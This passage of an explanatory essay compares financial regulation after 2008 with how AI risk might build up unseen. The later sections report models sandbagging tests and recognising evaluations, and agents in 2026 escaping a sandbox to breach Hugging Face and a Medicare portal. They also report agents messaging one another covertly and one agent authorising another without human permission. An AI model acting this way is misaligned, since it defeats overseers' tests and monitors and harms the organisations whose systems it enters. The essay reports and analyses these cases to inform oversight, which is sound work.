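In March 2026, under Bowman, the regulators proposed a reduction instead. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) cites staff estimates that CET1 requirements would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other large banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. The example bank from earlier sections, with risk-weighted assets of $500 billion, needs CET1 of 9%, or $45 billion. For a bank like this, the three plans would mean:

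| Plan | Change for the largest banks | Example bank |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | +$8.6 billion |
| September 2024 | +9% | +$4.1 billion |
| March 2026 | −4.8% | −$2.2 billion |

*The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements* (Getlen, 2026) gives a smaller reduction of 2.4% for the largest banks. The new Basel rules would raise their requirements by 1.4%, while a lower G-SIB surcharge would cut them by 3.8%, so none of the loosening in these figures comes from the international agreement. One part of the package is stricter in kind, because the largest banks would replace their two parallel capital calculations with a single one based on standardised methods (Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026)). This should leave banks less room to game risk weights.

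The regulators' main argument is that expensive rules have pushed lending out of banks. Nonbanks now make about half of new US construction loans, and the proposal says the post-crisis rules contributed to banks' retreat from making and servicing mortgages. This is a good macroprudential argument, because a risky loan doesn't become safer when a less supervised firm makes it. It is less clear that lower requirements would bring the lending back, because a bank that isn't using its existing surplus capital for loans may not lend more when that surplus grows slightly. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that large banks already had $175 billion of surplus capital, which they could use for loans or to buy back their own shares (Reuters' *Amerikanische Großbanken müssen künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* (2026)). The Federal Reserve expects the proposals to reduce required capital by $20 billion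 to $21 billion.

Barr cast the only vote against. He called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*) and told the Board that a weak American version of the Basel rules could start a "race to the bottom" among countries (Banking Dive). Like his opponents, other countries have a motive to loosen the rules, since their banks compete with American ones.

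The proposals were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told a House committee that she expected to finish the Basel rules before the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Banks were still asking for changes, though their executives no longer expected big ones. One rule they dislike would count 10% of unused credit lines as exposures even if the bank can cancel the lines at any time. Banks say this could force them to cut credit card limits. Regulators reply that a bank may not cancel the lines in a crisis. What happened with the promises banks made to their commercial-paper vehicles before 2008 supports the regulators.

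### The enhanced leverage ratio

The US had set its leverage requirement for G-SIBs above the international one. The parent company had to hold tier 1 capital of 5% of exposures, and its insured bank subsidiaries had to hold 6%. In November 2025 regulators replaced both figures with 3% plus half the G-SIB surcharge, and capped the surcharge portion at 1% for the subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve approved the change five to two, and it took effect in April 2026.

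For the example bank, with exposures of $1 trillion and a 2% surcharge, the parent's leverage requirement falls from $50 billion to $40 billion. Its overall requirement stays at $52.5 billion, because the risk-based requirement was already higher. Suppose all of its business is in one bank subsidiary. Subsidiaries don't face the surcharge, so the risk-based requirement there is 8.5%, or $42.5 billion. The subsidiary's leverage requirement falls from $60 billion to $40 billion, so its overall requirement falls by 29%, from $60 billion to $42.5 billion. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports similar actual figures, with a reduction of less than 2% for the parent companies and 28% for some subsidiaries.

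The argument for the change is based on some dealers' reluctance to buy Treasury bonds in March 2020. Greg Baer of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says in *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* that risk-based rules should be the binding ones. At the parent company, this seems right, and the new US requirement simply matches the Basel standard.

The case is weaker for the subsidiaries. The agencies point out that the parent generally can't pay the released capital out to its shareholders (Markets Media's *U.S. agencies issue final rule to modify regulatory capital*). But the parent can move the money out of the bank, which holds the insured deposits, and into another part of the group. A narrower rule could have exempted Treasury bonds from the calculation, as the Federal Reserve did temporarily in 2020.

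### Changes to supervision

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles that tell supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and have banks fix them early. Bowman bases these principles on SVB's failure. In a speech reported in The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that supervisors had raised 54 formal matters with the bank from 2019 onwards, none of which addressed its core financial risks. The findings of late 2021 did concern liquidity, so she may mean that supervisors asked for better tests and plans instead of a safer balance sheet. If so, she has a point, because a bank can improve its tests and plans without becoming any safer.

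The Federal Reserve has also started monthly reports that let examiners take unresolved concerns directly to senior officials, a sensible response to confusion about who can decide. Other changes reduce the pressure on banks. The Federal Reserve now counts a large bank as well managed even if it has a slightly deficient rating in one category. Banks without that status can find it hard to merge or open branches, and American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that only about a third of large banks were rated well managed in 2023. In November 2026, Hare, Steelman and colleagues reported in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had finalised new standards for formal criticism. When the agencies proposed these standards in 2025, they aimed to reserve such criticism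 mostly for practices likely to cause material financial harm.

Banks found the old ratings frustrating because most of them had plenty of capital and liquidity. But SVB also met its capital requirements until it failed, and bad management was one of the few early signs of trouble. A supervisor who must show that financial harm is likely may wait longer to act, and Starling identified the wish for certainty as a main reason for the delay at SVB.

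Supervisors also need enough staff. The FDIC admitted in 2023 that since 2020 about 40% of its large-bank examiner posts in New York had been vacant or filled by temporary staff (San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*). In October 2025 Bowman told employees that the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30%.

### Why the rules wore away

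Fading memory partly explains why the rules were loosened. No insured American bank failed in 2018, so members of Congress heard a lot about what the rules cost and saw no failures that stricter rules might have prevented. Within five months of SVB's failure, regulators proposed a large increase in capital requirements. But Barr had halved the proposed increase 14 months later, too soon for SVB's failure to have been forgotten, so there must have been other causes.

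Lobbying was one of them, because the costs of a capital rule fall on a few firms while the benefits are spread across many people. If equity costs a bank six percentage points more a year than debt, as in the earlier example, the 2023 plan would have cost the $1 trillion bank about $510 million a year. A bank facing that cost has good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and advertising to oppose the plan. Depositors and taxpayers gain from a lower chance of a crisis, but few of them will write to a regulator about risk weights. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, lobbied Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold and described his bank as low-risk.

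Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter rules, has sued the Federal Reserve and accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of big banks to shape the 2026 proposals. The Federal Reserve replied in November that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). But banks can lobby for a change that is also right, as they probably did with the leverage ratio for parent companies.

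Thresholds are easy to loosen because changing one number can release dozens of firms from a rule, and there is usually a respectable reason for some change, since inflation and growth gradually push smaller banks over a fixed dollar limit. The Federal Reserve is working on a proposal to adjust its limits every five years (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)). Automatic adjustment would remove one excuse for larger increases. The US economy grew by about 37% in current dollars between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold indexed to that growth would have risen from $50 billion to about $69 billion.

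Raising the threshold to $100 billion, as Tarullo suggested, probably corrected a rule whose burdens outweighed its benefits. The three large banks that failed in spring 2023 (SVB, Signature and First Republic) each had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, so none was among the banks that the 2018 act exempted outright. The mistake was mostly that the Federal Reserve required too little of banks above $100 billion.

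The act left that decision to the Federal Reserve's discretion, and how the Fed uses it changes with its appointees. Quarles used it to relax the rules, Barr tried to tighten them, and Bowman is relaxing them again. The plan for the largest banks went from a 19% increase to a 4.8% cut in less than three years, without any new law from Congress. Discretion also allowed Barr to respond to SVB within months. A fixed number in a statute is harder to raise or lower, and the $50 billion threshold lasted until 2018 even though one of the law's authors thought it was too low.

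## Making rules after a crisis: the case for and against

Governments usually wait for a disaster before they regulate finance. This is more defensible than it seems, partly because a crisis shows which dangers are real. In the years before 2008, many economists worried less about mortgage securities than about America's trade deficit. They feared that foreigners would stop lending to the US and that the dollar would collapse. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars because they seemed safe. A government that had regulated early might well have targeted the wrong danger.

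A crisis also makes agreement easier. The Basel Committee took five years, from 1999 to 2004, to agree on Basel II, the previous version of its capital rules. After Lehman failed, it agreed on Basel III in little more than two years, even though the new rules imposed far stricter requirements on banks. And a government that waits for a crisis avoids the cost of rules against dangers that never arise.

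### What the lesson of 2008 cost

The main argument against waiting is the price of the lesson. Economists have estimated it in several ways:

| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, Dallas Fed, 2013 | Compare US output with its pre-crisis trend | $6–14 trillion, or 40–90% of one year's output |
| Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, San Francisco Fed, 2018 | Use a statistical model to isolate the effect of the financial shocks of 2007 and 2008 | Output about 7% lower for good, or $70,000 per American over a lifetime |
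| Haldane, Bank of England, 2010 | Take world output lost in 2009 and assume that a quarter, half or all of the loss is permanent | $60–200 trillion worldwide |

Most of the variation comes from how long the damage lasts. US output was about $14.5 trillion in 2007, so a 7% loss is about $1 trillion a year. If the loss shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, the total is about $5 trillion. If it never shrinks, and future losses are discounted at 5% a year, the total is about $20 trillion.

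The higher figures probably overstate the losses the crisis caused. The boom had inflated output before 2007, so a trend drawn through those years may be too steep. Fernald, Hall, Stock and Watson (2017) also attribute most of the weak recovery to slow productivity growth and a shrinking share of adults in work, which they think had little to do with the crisis.

Even by the lowest American estimate, waiting for a crisis to show which rules are needed is very costly. But precaution can be expensive too. Suppose regulators can imagine 20 dangers as plausible as the one that struck, and a rule against each would cost 0.1% of output a year. Over 43 years, the average gap between crises in an OECD country, the rules would cost 86% of one year's output, close to the top of the Dallas Fed's range for the cost of the crisis. With five dangers they would cost about 22%, and acting early would be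 well worth it if the rules worked. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when nobody can narrow down the list of dangers.

Rules written after a crisis also tend to fit that crisis. The liquidity rules written after the defaults of 2008 favoured government-backed bonds, but losses on such bonds brought down Silicon Valley Bank when interest rates rose.

Then there is haste. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act six months before its own inquiry commission reported on the causes of the crisis.

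### Romano and Coffee

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks American financial law is usually made in response to a crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2013), she argues that legislators act before anyone properly understands the causes, and that even a good rule can become a bad one as markets change. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes how Congress repeatedly legislates in a crisis, when it knows little, and adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The flaws last, she argues, because checks and balances make any law hard to repeal, so regulation is easier to add than to remove.

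Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which a crisis law expires after a set number of years unless Congress renews it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that the law would also undergo a dedicated review after emotions had calmed.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, sees the same pattern but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) points out that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while financial firms are few, concentrated and well organised. Only a crash makes the public angry enough to outweigh the industry's lobbying, so a legislature that refuses to act after a crash will probably never act. Coffee also doubts the ratchet, arguing that regulation tightens after a crash and slackens as the public loses interest. A sunset clause would force reformers to win the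 same fight again after public support had faded.

Dodd-Frank is some good evidence for Romano's argument. The crude $50 billion threshold survived for eight years. Congress added provisions that had little to do with the crisis, such as a limit on debit-card fees, and left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely alone. It also told agencies to write nearly 400 rules. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano blames the cost of carrying out the law on its political origins.

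But leaving the details to agencies partly answers Romano's complaint about ignorance, since they wrote many of the rules years later and after public comment. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) sums up her theory as one of populist, panicked overreaction, but Dodd-Frank was not a panic measure, since Congress passed it 22 months after Lehman failed.

The idea that financial regulation works like a ratchet, with rules added but rarely removed, fits the later history badly. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, still describes new statutes piling up on old ones. But in December 2014 Congress used a spending bill needed to keep the government open to repeal most of a Dodd-Frank rule that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks. The New York Times had reported the year before that Citigroup's lobbyists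 drafted much of the repeal's text. The relief act of 2018 rolled back much more.

If a sunset clause had set Dodd-Frank to expire after seven years, in July 2017, its supporters would probably have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to renew it, and its opponents could have ended it by doing nothing. That June the House of Representatives voted 233 to 186 for a bill to abolish both the designation of nonbanks and the orderly liquidation authority, but the bill died in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes.

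Romano could reply that Congress does renew expiring laws when they are useful. After the attacks of September 2001, it agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism, and it has renewed that programme four times. But insurers and property developers lobbied hard for each renewal, and a capital rule has no comparable lobby behind it. The 2015 renewal even included an unrelated provision that loosened Dodd-Frank's rules on derivatives.

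Romano seems right about how little legislators know, and Coffee seems right about what would happen to their laws on the expiry date. But a law could include the review Romano proposes without the expiry date. It could require a full review after five years and stay in force unless Congress voted to change it.

### The derivatives regulator in 1998

Brooksley Born tried to act before a crisis. She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulated futures exchanges, and she was worried about derivatives that firms traded privately with one another. In May 1998 her agency asked for public comment on questions including whether dealers in these contracts should report their trades or hold more capital, but it didn't propose any rules.

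On the same day, Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC, issued a joint statement objecting to it. They soon asked Congress to stop her. Their best argument was that the law required futures to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC hinted that private swaps might be futures, a firm losing money on a swap might claim that the contract was void. This was a real problem, but Congress could have fixed it by confirming that existing contracts were valid.

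That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had begun the year with leverage of about 25 and held derivatives on more than $1 trillion of underlying assets. The Federal Reserve persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion into it. Even so, in October Congress barred Born's agency from writing new rules on these derivatives for about six months. She left in 1999. In December 2000, again as part of a large spending bill, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most private derivatives between large firms outside the CFTC's authority and gave the SEC very little power over them.

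AIG sold its credit default swaps under that law. It is hard to say how much Born could have changed, because the market in these swaps was still tiny in 1998 and her questions might have led nowhere. But if AIG had been required to report its trades, a supervisor could have counted the banks that relied on it. If it had also been required to post collateral from the start, the swaps would have been more expensive to sell, and it would probably have sold fewer. Dodd-Frank imposed both kinds of requirement in 2010.

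The episode is a reason to doubt that officials will learn from a small crisis without going through a large one. The hedge fund's near-failure cost taxpayers nothing and the economy kept growing, so officials could take it as a sign that the market can regulate itself.

### The boundary problem

Even a rule that arrives in time can shift risk to firms it doesn't cover. Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, called this the boundary problem in a 2008 article. A rule that constrains banks lowers their profits, so business moves to firms outside the rule. In a panic, people move their money back to banks for the protection banks enjoy, and the firms outside the rule lose funding when they most need it.

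Capital rules can have this effect even when a bank stays involved. The example bank needs capital of 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so if it lends a company $100 million at a risk weight of 100%, it needs $10.5 million of capital. If a fund makes the loan instead and borrows $60 million of the money from the bank, with the loan as security, the bank's claim might have a risk weight of only 20%, and the bank would need $1.26 million of capital.

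Some of that saving is justified, since the fund's investors take the first $40 million of losses. But the bank's supervisor now sees a loan to a fund and knows less about the company that ultimately has to repay the money. The economists Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein have studied this difference in capital treatment and think it helps explain why such funds have grown.

The best-known test came in 2013, when US regulators discouraged banks from lending to companies that already had a lot of debt. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* claims that nonbanks took over the business "dollar-for-dollar". Kim, Plosser and Santos, who studied the episode at the New York Fed, agree that much of the lending moved to nonbanks. They also found that these nonbanks then borrowed more from banks, so some of the risk returned to the banks.

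Critics of strict rules use cases like this to argue for looser ones. In a June speech covered in *Fed's Barr* (Campbell, 2026), Michael Barr argues instead that strong bank regulation also restrains nonbanks, and that lower capital requirements could produce a credit "sugar high". Bank regulation could plausibly restrain nonbanks that depend on banks for their leverage, but it wouldn't stop a fund that raises its money elsewhere.

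Private credit, mostly loans that investment funds make directly to companies, is the largest current example. US private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from about $240 billion in 2012, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). That is growth of about 17% a year. Bank rules were one cause, but interest rates were also very low for much of the period and investors were looking for better returns. Official statistics have been slow to catch up. The Federal Reserve's note on adding the sector to the national accounts, *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026), dates from October 2026.

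The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds high leverage, complexity and opacity in these markets. Some funds sold to individual investors have restricted how much investors can withdraw. Such a fund typically offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares each quarter, so if investors ask to sell 10%, each can sell only half of what they requested. The limit protects the fund from a fire sale, but it also gives investors who expect rationing a reason to ask early and to ask for more than they want.

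In May the Federal Reserve called the risks from private credit withdrawals "limited and manageable" (Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks* (2026)). In November it reported that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than arriving, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (2026). So far the money seems to be leaving gradually rather than in a run.

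Hedge funds are the more urgent worry, because they borrow for much shorter periods. Their leverage is at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to the same November report, cited in Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). Because the data start in 2013, we can't use them to compare today's leverage with 2007's. A few funds accounted for more than 90% of hedge funds' repo borrowing against British government bonds, which reached nearly £100 billion in November 2025, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*. The Bank of England adds that a small number of funds pursue similar trades in several countries' bond markets, and that hedge funds have sharply increased their leverage in shares, using money borrowed from large banks and dealers.

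Regulators know about these positions, whereas they did not know about direct repo in 2007. In November Barr warned of "self-reinforcing fire sales" if share prices fell sharply, though he also called the big banks' capital a "bulwark against spillovers" (Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*). The private-credit data are also improving. The Bank of England is running an exercise with fund managers and banks to find out how stress would spread through these markets, and it said in July that data gaps are shrinking (Bank of England (2026)).

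### When learning from disaster works

Waiting for a disaster and learning from it is a sensible policy under four conditions, and British pension funds come close to meeting them all.

Making rules after a crisis works only if the first crisis is survivable. In September 2022 the Bank of England stopped the fire sale of government bonds within about two weeks by buying £19 billion of them, which it later sold at a profit. The 2008 crisis did far more damage but was also survivable, partly because governments could still borrow enough to rescue the banks. It is much less certain that a first AI disaster would be survivable.

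Investigators also have to be able to find the causes. In the British case this took only weeks, because the funds had all made much the same leveraged trade. After 2008, economists argued about the run on repo for ten years, partly because data were missing.

A lesson from a crisis is useful only if something similar happens again. When war in the Middle East unsettled bond markets in 2026, selling by hedge funds made the price movements worse, but the market kept working. The Bank of England partly attributes this to the resilience that pension strategies and money market funds had built up in recent years. Banking crises also recur, but decades apart and in a different form each time.

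Finally, the rules have to outlast the memory of the disaster. The British rules are too recent to judge, but an American air safety rule suggests that it helps to have an organized group defending them. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress passed a law that led to a requirement of 1,500 flying hours for most new airline co-pilots. The rule wouldn't have kept either pilot in the crash out of the cockpit, since both already had more hours than that, but it has lasted because the pilots' union defends it.

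## Whether AI risk can build up unseen

AI risk can stay hidden in the same three ways that financial risk did before 2008: nobody measures it, people misread the measurements, or people see the risk and don't act on it. Most of the evidence is recent and much of it comes from the companies involved, but by the end of 2026 it included real incidents as well as thought experiments.

### Tests that models recognise

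Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use capability evaluations to find out what a new model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers. An evaluation can miss an ability because the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools, or because the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in which models deliberately did badly on tests. Van der Weij and colleagues told models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on general questions. Meinke and colleagues gave no such instruction, but let models read a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skill if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions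 correctly when a high score had no such consequence, and 34% when it did.

A model can only adjust its behaviour to a test if it can recognise one. Needham and colleagues examined whether models can do so in 2025 by asking them whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. The area under the ROC curve, which economists also use to evaluate crisis indicators, was 0.83 for the best model and 0.92 for human judges. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, lists models' growing ability to tell tests from real use as a reason dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

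Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Suppose one in ten new models has a dangerous tendency, a test reveals it 80% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test, and safe models always pass.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
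|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2% |
| Half the time | 60% | 6% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, every model passes the test, but the developer learns nothing from the results. A failure would still be informative. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so good results are likely to become less informative as models become more dangerous.

A model's ability to recognize tests also makes it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

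### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Developers use their models internally before outsiders see them. Mehta points out that these internal versions are often the most capable and among the least regulated, because most rules apply when a company releases a product. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but it largely leaves out tools a company never intends to sell.

The main case so far involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody told them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging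 Face systems, companies say* give this sequence:

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent leaving messages for other agents, and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | An outage and security holes in a shared internal service |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an autonomous agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual use of credentials |
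| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | The link between its agents and Hugging Face |

All three kinds of hidden risk appear in this record. The team that saw the traffic in May had the most important fact seven weeks before anyone acted on it. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages or did not see why they mattered. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, repaired the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers understood what the May traffic meant only after a July audit. OpenAI's account mentions only the alert of 19 July and the investigation that followed, not an audit.

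OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests, although it already had software that reads what a model writes while working through a task and flags signs of misconduct. The company ran that software on many training runs and on most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since its researchers had improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

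When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found a gradual build-up. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system became more frequent, and the training process then rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. Charting either trend in June would have given a useful warning, but nobody did so.

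The agents also knew they were being tested, which didn't make them behave better. Many already had the right answer but carried on for days because they wrongly thought the scoring required more, and they gained nothing by continuing. A model that recognizes a test can therefore look worse than it would be in ordinary use, as well as better.

Outsiders have checked only part of this story. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents worked together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that METR said its review would not be a full investigation of root causes. The review period also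 excludes the weeks in which the warning signs went unheeded, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about May and June.

### Incidents that came to light later

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had this evidence but had not searched for it until then. If each incident was in one transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 contained an incident, and a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had roughly a 3% chance of seeing any of them.

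News of a breach in Australia took longer to reach those affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released in November. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff there saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

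Public databases can't fill this gap if they rely on the press. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, classifies news articles (see OECD, *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*, 2026), and all summer it had none about the Medicare breach. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concludes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The banks that bought cover from AIG were in a similar position.

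### Many users of the same model

If hundreds of services depend on one model, a flaw in it can disrupt all of them at once. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this from separate models failing together because their developers used similar data or designs.

AI failures that share a cause follow the same arithmetic as mortgage defaults that share a cause. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1% chance a year of a serious AI failure. The expected number of failures is one a year, whether or not they use the same model. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five organisations fail in the same year is about 0.05%. If all 100 depend on one model and fail only when it does, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together, and in other years none of them fails.

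Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even across developers. The study tested models on exam questions, and nobody has measured how often such overlap would disrupt real services.

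The agents at OpenAI were copies of one model, but they did not all behave alike. Some saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. One agent tried to stop the transfer of private data. But agents also adopted goals from one another's messages, so a failure could spread to copies that would not have gone wrong on their own.

There is little data on how many organisations depend on a given model. A developer knows its direct customers, but it may not know who relies on the products those customers build.

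### Control given away in small steps

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI seizing it. They say people have control only if someone can notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference, and is accountable for failing to do so.

An office might let an AI system draft letters, then send the routine ones, and then decide which ones are routine. Each step would save time and seem to work. After the third step, a manager would still have the authority to overrule the system but would no longer see the letters that might need correcting.

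Something similar has already happened with the checking of AI. Reading a billion agent runs, at one minute each, would take a person about 1,900 years without a break. OpenAI therefore uses AI monitors, and for severe cases it is working towards shutdown procedures that need no human decision. This is sensible because the agents work faster than people can respond, but it means that people depend on one AI system to check whether another is safe.

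In the July incident, one agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission to go further. Another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated that message as authorisation, although no person had given permission. The incident supports the argument, but it is only one case, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not measure how far delegation has gone elsewhere.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

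Handing over control in small steps is one way modest changes could add up to a large danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a general account of how such changes might end in catastrophe. In the usual picture, which she calls decisive, a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative picture, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

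Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. Each harm makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage mass unemployment.

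The argument holds only if society repairs the damage more slowly than AI causes it. Suppose AI reduces a society's resilience by 5 points a year on a 100-point scale, and institutions repair 20% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 25 points, where repairs equal new harm. If institutions repair only 5% a year, the damage keeps rising towards 100. Even a long list of harms can't establish which case we are in.

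The scenario also relies on large harms, such as small laboratories using AI to design deadlier pathogens, which could cause a disaster without any gradual loss of resilience. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical threshold, so an observer in 2026 could not tell whether society was approaching it or going through a temporary setback.

The financial crisis supports about half of Kasirzadeh's account. Leverage built up slowly until limited subprime losses could set off a collapse, but the collapse was not permanent. Kasirzadeh's argument shows that a serious danger can look minor until a shock arrives, and that someone who tests only single models could miss it. The claim that AI could cause an unrecoverable collapse in this way goes much further, and so far it rests on a thought experiment.

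### The case that AI risk is visible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument on the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from the use of AI in the economy, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electricity. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes could do serious harm, and a system would have to work reliably in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with critical ones. On this view, failures will appear while they are still small, leaving time to fix them.

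AI products are also far more exposed to scrutiny than mortgage securities were. Probably more than a billion people use them, and researchers, journalists and hackers have good reasons to publicise faults.

The 2026 incidents also support this side. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, before it knew who was responsible. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited to several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, with no sign of changes to the public models. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that the techniques were mostly familiar from human attacks, which suggests ordinary security measures can work against them. OpenAI named its own models as responsible one day after making the connection, and a detailed technical report followed within six weeks. AI developers also keep transcripts and can search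 them years later, which nobody could do for the run on repo.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that the incidents did no significant damage but says that we can't count on this in future. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can control more capable agents. There may also be incidents that nobody has found. The Australian agency learned of its breach only because OpenAI told it.

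The optimists' argument is strong for AI products in public use but much weaker for models inside the companies. A developer can use its own newest model even if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI, and a billion users can't find faults in a model they have never used. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means their experience is a poor guide to how the same model behaves without those safeguards.

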